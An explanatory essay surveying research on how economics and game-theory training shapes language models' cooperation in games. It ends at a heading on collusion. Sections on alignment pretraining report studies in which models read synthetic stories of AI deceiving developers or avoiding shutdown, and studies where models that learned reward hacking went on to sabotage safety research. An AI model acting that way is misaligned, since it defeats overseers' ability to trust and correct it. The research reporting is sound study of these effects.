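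Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback taught models to give. They also suggest that reasoning made models greedy because its techniques descend partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The explanation for giving fits poorly with the Llama base model that cooperated before it received any human feedback. The explanation for greed is speculative, since a model that practises on mathematics problems has no opponent to beat.

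The models' explanations offer some evidence that economics plays a role. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons models gave for their choices. Models whose cooperation declined were 32 percentage points more likely to appeal to Nash equilibrium than those whose cooperation increased. But this pattern came mainly from o1-mini, and it is evidence only of generic performativity.

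None of these comparisons can show whether reasoning training creates selfish play or brings out game theory that the model learned in pretraining. If a model that has read game theory cooperates 90% of the time before reasoning training and 20% afterwards, either explanation could account for the drop. Distinguishing them would require testing a model that has never read any game theory.

| | Before reasoning training | After, if training creates selfish play | After, if training brings out game theory |
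|---|---|---|---|
| **Has read game theory** | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| **Has not read game theory** | 90% | 20% | 90% |

The models in these studies almost certainly all belong in the top row, because their pretraining text includes so much of the internet. Researchers could use Olmo 3's checkpoints to fill in that row for one model, but they would have to change a model's pretraining text to fill in the bottom row.

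## Experiments that teach models economics

The most direct test is to teach a model some economics and compare how it plays before and after. A few research teams have tried this, but they taught such different things that they answered different questions. One team had a model practise exam-style problems, another had a model copy a selfish player's choices, and a third gave models short written lessons just before a game.

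### Practice on economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a model they call Recon. They started with a small model that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1. They collected 2,100 economics problems with known answers, using 1,800 for training and 300 for testing. A larger model solved 868 of the 1,800 training problems correctly, and they first trained Recon to imitate those worked solutions. They then trained it by trial and error, giving it 5 points for an exactly correct answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. The training never rewarded Recon for doing well in a game.

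The problems taught more than selfishness. The 1,800 problems included 650 about repeated games, 250 of which asked about strategies that sustain cooperation by threatening punishment. Another 250 asked for backward induction. In one training problem, two firms choose whether to compete on price or collude. Each earns $98,183 if both collude and $43,335 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns $77,043 and the other earns $56,331. Each firm earns more by colluding whatever its rival does, so a solver who assumes that both firms are selfish will conclude that they cooperate.

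Training raised the number of test problems Recon solved from 145 to 186 out of 300. Zhou and colleagues then had two copies of the model play each other in ten games it had not practised, 20 times each, and counted how often the copies' choices formed a Nash equilibrium.

| Game | Original model | After worked solutions | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
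| Stag hunt | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Wait-Go | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Duopoly | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Escalation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Monopoly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hot-Cold | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Draco | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Trigame | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.59** | **0.63** | **0.69** |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on economics problems gave the model a general tendency towards equilibrium play. But most of these games cannot show whether a model has become more selfish. Only the prisoner's dilemma and the duopoly have an equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated.

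Training changed play little in either of those two games. Copies of the original model already defected against each other in 19 of 20 prisoner's dilemmas, so training could add at most one more case. In the duopoly, the game that most resembles a market, two firms each choose one of six levels of output. They earn 6 each at the equilibrium, but would earn 7 each if both produced one level less. The original model reached the equilibrium in 3 of 20 games and Recon in 2, so training on economics made no visible difference.

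The largest gain was in the Wait-Go game, where two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who waits gets 0, and one who goes while the other waits gets 2. If both go, they crash and get −4 each. The game has equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, but these are difficult for two copies of one model to reach because they tend to make the same choice. If each copy independently goes with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one goes is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one-half. In the only equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each goes with probability 1/3, so even with two perfectly selfish players, exactly one would go only 44% of the time.

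Recon coordinated successfully in the Wait-Go game 65% of the time. It may have learned to use the players' names or positions to decide who goes first, or the result may be chance, since 20 coin tosses produce 13 or more heads about 13% of the time. Either way, the improvement is in coordination and doesn't suggest greater selfishness. Without the Wait-Go game, the average rises only from 0.63 to 0.69.

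The stag hunt result is ambiguous because the game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt hare and a better one where both hunt stag. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which assembled the ten games, reported both how often models reached any equilibrium and how often they reached the better one. In its tests, Claude 3 Opus reached an equilibrium in nine stag hunts out of ten, but never the one where both hunt stag. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which they counted, so the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 could mean more trust or more mistrust. It could also be chance, as it amounts to only two more plays out of 20. In eight of the ten games, the count changed by three plays or fewer.

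Hot-Cold, the other game with a large gain, does call for textbook reasoning. The first player has to predict that the second will choose the option with the highest payoff for the second player. Recon was trained on many problems of this type, so the training plausibly helped. But Zhou and colleagues did not train a control model on as many mathematics or logic problems, which might have helped just as much. A similar small model without reasoning training reached equilibrium only 35% of the time, compared with 59% for the reasoning model that Recon started from. General reasoning training may therefore matter more than training in economics.

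Recon's written reasoning also changed. In the Draco game, it referred to backward induction and subgame-perfect equilibrium, a form of Nash equilibrium for games played in turns. The version that had only studied worked solutions chose the same move without naming either idea. Recon's use of the theory's terms is generic performativity, but in this example it made no difference to the choice.

### Training a model to choose like homo economicus

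Recon learned to solve problems about players. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead trained GPT-4o to choose as a particular player would. One version learned to choose like homo economicus, and another like *homo moralis*, a player who also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. This idea is based on Kant's ethics.

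Suppose that E(*x*, *y*) is a player's expected payoff when it uses strategy *x* and expects the other player to use strategy *y*. Homo economicus chooses *x* to make this as large as possible. Homo moralis maximises

(1 − κ) · E(*x*, *y*) + κ · E(*x*, *x*),

where E(*x*, *x*) is what it would earn if the other player used its strategy too. When κ is 0, homo moralis is the same as homo economicus. Lu and colleagues set κ at 0.5.

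All the training examples used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees what the first did. In one example, the players get 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A player doesn't know whether it will move first or second, so it has to plan for both.

The examples used a 28% chance that the other player would cooperate after a cooperative first move and an 11% chance after a defection. These were the average expectations people had of one another in an earlier experiment. A selfish player should always defect when moving second but should cooperate when moving first. Cooperating first has an expected payoff of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or about 47, compared with 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38, or about 44, for defecting.

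Homo moralis would also cooperate when moving second after a cooperative first move. Defecting would earn it 9 more points, but if everybody followed that strategy, players would get 34 when moving first and 90 when moving second. That averages 62, compared with 81 from mutual cooperation.

Lu and colleagues trained each version of GPT-4o on only 400 examples, with different payoffs and written-out reasoning. They then gave the models three games that 112 people had played in the earlier experiment. In the trust game, the first player can invest points, which grow, and the second then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. In this version of the ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal or an unequal split, and both players get 10 points if the responder rejects it. The researchers also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, without extra training.

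| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained on homo economicus | GPT-4o trained on homo moralis | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
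| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

In the game it had practised, the version trained on homo economicus learned to exploit cooperative partners every time. When Lu and colleagues described GPT-4o as purely self-interested in the prompt, without this training, it still cooperated almost every time after its partner did. But GPT-4o is an old model, and it was also the exception when Tewolde and colleagues told it and newer models to maximise their points.

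The selfishness carried over poorly to the other games. Once the first player has invested in the trust game, the second faces the same kind of choice as after a cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma. The second player can share, which gives both a moderate payoff, or take more and leave the first with little. The trained model always took more in the prisoner's dilemma but shared 55% of the time in the trust game. It also shared more often when it had more to gain from selfishness: about a third of the time when it could have kept 80 points, and about three-quarters of the time when it could have kept 90. Selfishness would have left the first player with 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second, but that difference should not matter to homo economicus.

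In the ultimatum game, the training sometimes made the model less like homo economicus. A selfish responder would accept 15 points out of 100, because rejecting the offer would leave it with only 10. The original GPT-4o accepted such offers 54% of the time, but the version trained on homo economicus always rejected them.

Small details of the training also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained another version on homo economicus without cues about the agent's identity. They describe the effect of leaving out the cues as limited, but that version shared the proceeds in the trust game only 9% of the time.

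o3-mini came much closer to homo economicus in all three games, although nobody had trained it specifically to act that way. It differs from GPT-4o in many respects, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. One difference is that it could reason before answering, while the test limited GPT-4o's answers to 20 characters. If the trained versions faced the same limit, they had no room to write out the calculations they had practised.

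### Estimated preferences and stated beliefs

Lu and colleagues also summarised each model's play with a formula used for the human players. The formula takes the payoff for homo moralis and subtracts α for each point a player is behind the other (envy) and β for each point the player is ahead (guilt).

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
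| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Trained on homo economicus | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Values used in its training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on homo moralis | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Values used in its training | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Suppose a player can split 90 points equally with a partner or take all 90, leaving the partner with 10 points from elsewhere. Taking everything gains the player 45 points and puts it 80 ahead. With GPT-4o's original guilt of 0.61, being 80 points ahead lowers its utility by about 49, which outweighs the 45-point gain, so it shares. With its guilt of 0.22 after training, the reduction is only about 18, so it takes the 90. Training on homo economicus reduced the model's guilt to roughly the human level but did not remove it. The Kantian weight moved away from homo economicus, rising from 0.05 to 0.17.

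Lu and colleagues present these numbers as a summary of how the models behave and don't claim to have measured their motives. The estimates are unstable. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes the same project but puts the original GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67 and its envy at 0.18.

The researchers also asked the models to predict what the other player would do. The version trained on homo economicus predicted that the second player would cooperate about half the time after the first player cooperated, and almost as often after the first player defected. A selfish first mover with those beliefs should defect. In one of the test games, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. By the model's own estimates, cooperating first would earn about 28 points on average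 and defecting first about 50. The model cooperated every time, and it made the same mistake in all five other versions of the game.

Lu and colleagues suggest that their selection of examples caused this. They favoured payoffs where homo economicus chooses differently from other kinds of player, and in many of those it cooperates when moving first. However, even if the model had kept the lower expectations used in training, cooperating first would clearly have been the better choice in only one of the six test games. The model seems to have learned the rule "cooperate first, defect second" instead of the calculation behind it. Chen and colleagues say that the trained models' beliefs fit their best responses, which overstates how consistent this version is.

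The version trained on homo moralis was more sensitive to payoffs. It nearly always returned cooperation in five of the six prisoner's dilemmas, but only 32% of the time in the one just described. If everybody in that game defected when moving first and cooperated when moving second, players would average 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. A Kantian player may therefore prefer this rule, even though it looks unfair in any single game.

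Lu and colleagues then tested the models on pricing and on dilemmas about self-driving cars. The version trained on homo economicus rated its willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Its rating was 87.5 out of 100 when it imagined riding with a colleague and 20 with a relative. The researchers interpret this as self-interest responding to higher stakes. But both scenarios put the model in the car, so a purely selfish buyer would have been equally reluctant each time. Favouring relatives is common in people but isn't part of homo economicus.

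### Lessons in the prompt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, taught models without changing their weights. Groups of four models from 2024 played a short prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson of two or three sentences based on the results, and the researchers put it at the start of the prompts for later games. Each group then played ten rounds of a public goods game in which a player could spend one token to take three away from another player. The prompts told every player to maximise its own score.

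| Before the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No earlier games or lessons | 211.7 |
| Public goods game and lesson only | 199.0 |
| Same games and lessons in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games and lessons in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All three games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The neutral lessons gave only vague advice, such as considering the options carefully. Madmoun and Lahlou blame the lower payoffs on the content of the strategic lessons, since the models had played the same games in both cases.

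One of those lessons, based on three rounds of the four-player prisoner's dilemma, described defecting from the first round as "the dominant strategy". This is wrong, so the models were learning a cruder theory than the one in textbooks. If the other three players cooperate until somebody defects, a player who defects throughout earns 15 points in the first round and 3 in each of the next two, for a total of 21. A player who cooperates twice and then defects earns 9, 9 and 15, for a total of 33.

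In what Madmoun and Lahlou call "learned pessimism", a model learns to expect betrayal in games where defection makes sense, then carries that expectation into a game where cooperation could work. One model defected in the first round of the final game because it inferred from the earlier lessons that everyone else would. The researchers found this pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from groups given strategic lessons, and in under 5% from groups given neutral ones. Both sets of groups had the same instruction to maximise points, so the lessons probably worked by changing what the models expected of one another, as the textbook did in the guilt example.

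But the models didn't behave like homo economicus, even though the lessons had taught them to expect selfishness from others. Selfish players who reasoned back from the tenth round would contribute nothing and never spend tokens on punishment, so each would keep 20 tokens a round and finish with 200. The groups with strategic lessons averaged 153.6, which is possible only if they spent heavily on punishment. Each token spent on it destroys four in total, so a group must have spent at least 46 tokens to end up that far below 200.

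The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate experiment on one-word messages, groups without lessons or messages averaged only 184.4 in what appears to be the same final game, compared with 211.7 here. Vague advice also raised payoffs by almost 40 points over no advice, which is odd. Madmoun and Lahlou report a cooperation rate of 0% with both kinds of lesson, but this can't refer to average contributions, because players must have put in at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round to average 251.1.

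Madmoun and Lahlou are cautious about what caused the harm. They put games that favour defection first and did not try starting with games that favour cooperation. They also did not test lessons written by people, or whether training on the lessons would have the same effect as reading them. Their experiment is closest to the one by Ifcher and Zarghamee, whose students also read a short lesson and played minutes later.

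### Rewards for moral play

Training on games can also make a model less selfish. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trained a small model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, rewarding it according to moral rules. One rule rewarded the combined payoff of both players, which makes cooperation the best choice in every round. Another penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, much like the guilt in the earlier example. Such rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had already learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games.

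*MoralReason* (2025) criticises this work for testing models on games close to the one used for training. Its own experiments rewarded a model for following a particular moral theory in written dilemmas, then tested it on new ones. Training on duty-based ethics raised the model's agreement score for that theory by 0.45, to 0.66, while its score for utilitarianism ended at only 0.27. Because the model was judging stories, these results don't show how it would play when its own payoff was at stake.

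Training with the moral rewards and Lu and colleagues' training on homo economicus both used the prisoner's dilemma, but the models learned opposite lessons from it. Practice with the game therefore has no fixed effect on selfishness, and much depends on which choices the training reinforces.

### Textbooks in pretraining

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of textbook game theory in a model's pretraining data and then measured how the model plays. The existing studies are a poor substitute because they teach the behaviour much more directly than a textbook does. Lu and colleagues' examples for homo economicus first told the model to maximise its expected payoff, then showed it how. A textbook mostly describes what such a player would do, and a model can learn to predict that description without behaving that way itself, as it can with a villain's lines in a novel.

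All these experiments also started with models whose earlier training had almost certainly included a lot of game theory. The experiments therefore measure the effect of additional training in economics, not the effect of the game theory the models had already been trained on.

Reading game theory isn't enough to make a model play selfishly. Before Lu and colleagues trained it, GPT-4o could already explain the prisoner's dilemma, yet it cooperated 97% of the time when moving first. It is unknown whether it would have cooperated even more without having read the theory. Researchers have begun to run pretraining experiments on this kind of question, but they vary what models read about AI rather than about game theory.

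## Whether models act out what their training text describes

In the simplest case, training on a textbook would make a model selfish because the model acts out the behavior the text describes. The best evidence that models sometimes do this comes from models trained on text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly.

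### Text about AI in pretraining

The researchers trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. For the other two, they combined the ordinary text with synthetic documents that other language models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems facing a hard choice. In one model's set, the AI systems did what their developers would want, and in the other's they took a misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown.

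The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation in which the model was an AI assistant and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so they could test whether an effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

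| Misaligned choices before post-training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Memorization could explain part of the drop from 45% to 9%, since the model had read thousands of stories about each situation. But the drop was almost as large on the questions without matching documents, so the model had probably learned something more general about how AI systems behave.

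Text about misaligned AI had a much weaker effect, and only on the matching questions. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so many stories of dangerous AI that a few more make little difference. If the same is true of game theory, training a model on more of it would change little, even if removing all of it from the training data would change a lot. Experiments that add economics training to a finished model could then miss most of the effect.

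Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on human-style preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, so the gap had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25. The model that had read extra stories about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training, which would be closer to counterperformativity.

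The researchers could afford only one training run for each kind of text and did not use reasoning training. Their models were too small to work as agents.

### What survives further training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training in mathematics and code, but no safety training.

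On the questions Tice and colleagues used, the three copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the copies that had read about aligned and misaligned AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about misaligned AI, however the story ends, may make the issue more noticeable to a model during later training. The experiment used only one set of documents, but it gives good reason not to predict an agent's behaviour from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

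*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to economics. It uses an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. One model read documents about clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crews, while another read about clerks who follow a charter whose rules for sharing out work never mention cost. Both models then trained on the same 8,192 example assignments, in which the two motives always led to the same choice.

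In test cases where the motives conflicted, the first model chose the profitable crew 92% of the time and the second followed the charter 90% of the time. The models had learned different goals from the same examples because they had previously been trained on different text. Training on game theory could plausibly have the same kind of effect. A selfish agent and a cooperative one would give the same answer to many post-training tasks, so the text a model was trained on earlier could affect which motive it learns from them.

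However, the effect was easy to undo. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In real post-training, even a small share of examples in which the assistant gives something up for someone else could outweigh a large amount of training text about homo economicus. Examples that reward a high score at others' expense could have the opposite effect.

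Descriptions also worked less well than demonstrations. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the later examples covered only five. Documents about the other two raised the largest model's rate of following them from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing clerks applying them. In a game theory textbook, the worked examples may likewise affect a model more than the definition of a rational player.

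*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports another effect that faded. A small Llama model trained on about 3,000 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning. A copy trained on questions and answers with similar content, but far fewer tokens, scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

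### New associations and old ones

Text can also affect what a model learns from its own behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) builds on a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding problems that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour.

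Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents could provide the same protection. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably, even when the researchers argued with it. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

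The documents had also made Llama somewhat misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar problem with text that linked cheating to misalignment, and avoided it only when documents about reward hacking made up 1% of the mix.

A different set of documents, which described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, worked as intended. A model that read them and then learned to cheat gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Learning to cheat without reading them had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one.

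If they are right, game theory should have the most influence in situations that no other training text describes. Payoff tables appear mainly in economics and mathematics, so a model may readily associate them with dominant strategies. But many novels, advice columns and arguments deal with letting down a friend, and a chapter on the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to change what a model has learned from them.

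### From AI systems to abstract players

The documents in these experiments describe AI systems, and the models have learned that they are AI systems. A game theory textbook instead describes a Player 1 who defects. To act on that description, a model has to treat its own situation as a game and take on the role of a rational player.

A prompt that tells the model to maximise its points supplies that role. Without such a prompt, the model may act as a helpful assistant instead, and much of the text about AI assistants describes them as eager to please. But some economic text also describes AI. Textbooks on artificial intelligence often define a rational agent as one that chooses the action with the highest expected value, and many papers report that language models defect. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such passages could affect a model's behaviour more than the standard story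 of two prisoners.

The amount of text also differs. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be 59 billion, or nearly 200,000 textbooks of 300,000 tokens each. Game theory almost certainly makes up much less than 1% of the web. But Tice and colleagues also found that 500 million tokens near the end of training, or fewer than 1,700 textbooks, worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout. The timing of economics exercises may therefore matter more than their share of the training data.

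The same training data also includes behavioural economics, popular accounts that praise tit for tat, and many stories of people keeping promises. If a model acted out what its training text describes, the wording of the prompt would probably have a large influence on which of these it followed.

Textbooks often warn that real people don't play like homo economicus. The warning may have little effect on models, because a model trained on a negated claim can learn the claim without the negation. Baines and colleagues cite 2026 work by Mayne and colleagues in which models failed to learn negations from their training documents.

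### Recognising the game

A model may also recognise a game and repeat the answer it has read. This is hard to rule out, as a dispute about social conventions shows. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of models play a naming game. In each round, two models each chose from a list of options, such as the letters F and J. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each model saw only its own past rounds, yet whole populations settled on one option. The paper describes this as a convention that emerged spontaneously.

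Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the same description to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most models recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to repeat it. They were less reliable at predicting that play would settle on a single choice, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the behaviour alone cannot show whether the models developed a convention or reproduced published findings. They call the second possibility data leakage, meaning that the test material was also in the training data.

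Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli responded to the data leakage objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether they were playing with one other player or a population, and the models always answered one player. In a two-player game, the best strategy is to stick with whatever worked first, but in a population this strategy would prevent agreement. Suppose A and B first match on F, while C and D first match on J. If all four stick with their first success, A and C will fail to match every time they meet. To reach agreement, the models must therefore have adjusted to new partners. Small groups that always chose another option could also overturn an established convention, which an outcome remembered from training text would not explain.

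The reply is convincing about conventions, because a model can't learn from a textbook whether a population will choose F or J. It is less convincing about the prisoner's dilemma, which has a famous answer. Ashery and colleagues chose their game partly because it had no such answer. They also mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models attributed their ultimatum game choices to the published literature. But asking a model what a game resembles prompts it to come up with a name, so its answer doesn't prove that it made that connection while playing.

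Barrie and Törnberg compare data leakage to Giddens's argument that social science changes the behaviour it describes. As a human example, they cite Carter and Irons for the claim that economics students reach equilibrium more often in coordination games. This is a poor example because Carter and Irons used an ultimatum game and attributed the difference to selection into economics rather than training in it.

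A model may defect in a game because it remembers the textbook answer. This spoils an experiment that uses models as stand-ins for people, but it is also one way game theory could shape AI behaviour. It is a case of Barnesian performativity, in which using a theory makes behaviour more like what the theory describes. The effect may be narrow, though, if it depends on the model recognising the game. A model that defects only in recognisable games might bargain quite differently over a supply contract, which doesn't come with a payoff table.

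### Disguises and labels

One way to test for recall is to disguise a game without changing its structure. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) does this with noughts and crosses. Instead of marking a grid, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

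| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Models often recognised the game in this form, but much less often in a harder version of the number game and in a story. They played about equally well in all of them, so their play didn't depend much on knowing the game's name. This result may not carry over to social dilemmas, where a model has to choose a goal as well as a strategy for reaching it. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma, their small Llama model went from almost never cooperating to cooperating about half the time.

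Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for a more general mechanism inside another small Llama model. In the dictator game, the model gave away 49% of the money when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish. They found how the model's internal activity differed between the two cases and used those differences to adjust the model directly, without telling it how to behave.

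The adjustment also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16% of its money, but it invested 43% when the researchers pushed it toward generosity and 3% when they pushed it toward selfishness. The adjustment hardly affected its answers to three number puzzles. If the model had looked up a separate answer for each game, an adjustment found in one game would be unlikely to work in the others.

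Adjusting the model in the generous direction also raised the lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. Generosity wouldn't lead a responder to demand more, so the adjustment seems to move the model between preferring equal splits and acting much like homo economicus. The experiment doesn't show which training text produced this tendency.

People respond to labels too. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Liberman and colleagues in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". In other experiments, people were less generous when the instructions called giving "boosting" instead of "donating", and rejected low offers less often when the instructions called rejecting "decreasing the proposer's payoff".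 The payoffs were the same under each label, so homo economicus would choose the same way unless the label changed what it expected of others, which a name like Wall Street could easily do.

A model can play the same game differently when the prompt is in another language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models cooperated up to 29 percentage points more in a public goods game when prompted in English than in Vietnamese, although the dominant strategy is the same in both languages. The models may have learned different habits from English and Vietnamese text, or they may have understood one prompt better.

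Models can also mistake one game for another. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 tended to treat other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that did this in a stag hunt might defect, as theory prescribes in the prisoner's dilemma, even though theory allows cooperation in a stag hunt. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested always cooperated in the harmony game.

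Researchers can't tell why a change in wording affects a model's behaviour unless they change one thing at a time. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two versions of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One names the game and offers the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other leaves out the name and gives the model the choice to cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A model that cooperated more in the second version might have failed to recognise the game or might have responded to the moral language.

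### Knowing a strategy and playing it

A model may learn a theory and recognise where it applies, but still not act on it. Baines and colleagues saw this in a model that had read the charter and was then trained further by reward. In its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word to narrow down the crews, then chose the cheapest one anyway. The models whose behaviour had changed after 2% of conflicting examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model what it values, or what game theory recommends, is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

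Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured a similar gap in three models with public weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The models played repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a game in which players try to identify an impostor. The researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the models' internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same questions.

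The models often failed to use the information the probes found. They would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games if they had chosen the best action given that information. Adding it to the prompt did not consistently help, and some models favoured the action labelled with a particular letter regardless of the payoffs.

A model's choice may not reveal what it expects its partner to do. In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, suppose a model's internal activity implies a 90% chance that its partner will hunt stag. Hunting stag is then worth 3.6 on average, but the model picks the hare. An experimenter who sees only the choice would conclude that the model mistrusts its partner, when it has failed to act on a fairly trusting expectation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) offers a way to look for such cases. It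 studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the prompt doesn't name. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, it estimates the probability the model assigns to its opponent always cooperating, and the probability that the model will defect.

The 95% figure may overstate the problem. The researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so a probe may extract information that the model cannot use when it chooses. The prompt in the repeated games also required a single letter with no explanation. A model that can write out its reasoning may do better, as the thinking models in Affonso's study did in games of strategic depth.

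## What textbook play means for cooperation and competition

Whether it would be bad for AI agents to play like homo economicus depends on the game and on who it affects besides the players. In a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium play leaves both players worse off than if they had both cooperated, and nobody else gains. Two rival shops face a similar choice when they decide whether to undercut each other, but if they "cooperate" by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers never agree to do it. Equilibrium play between sellers therefore usually protects buyers.

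### When cooperation means collusion

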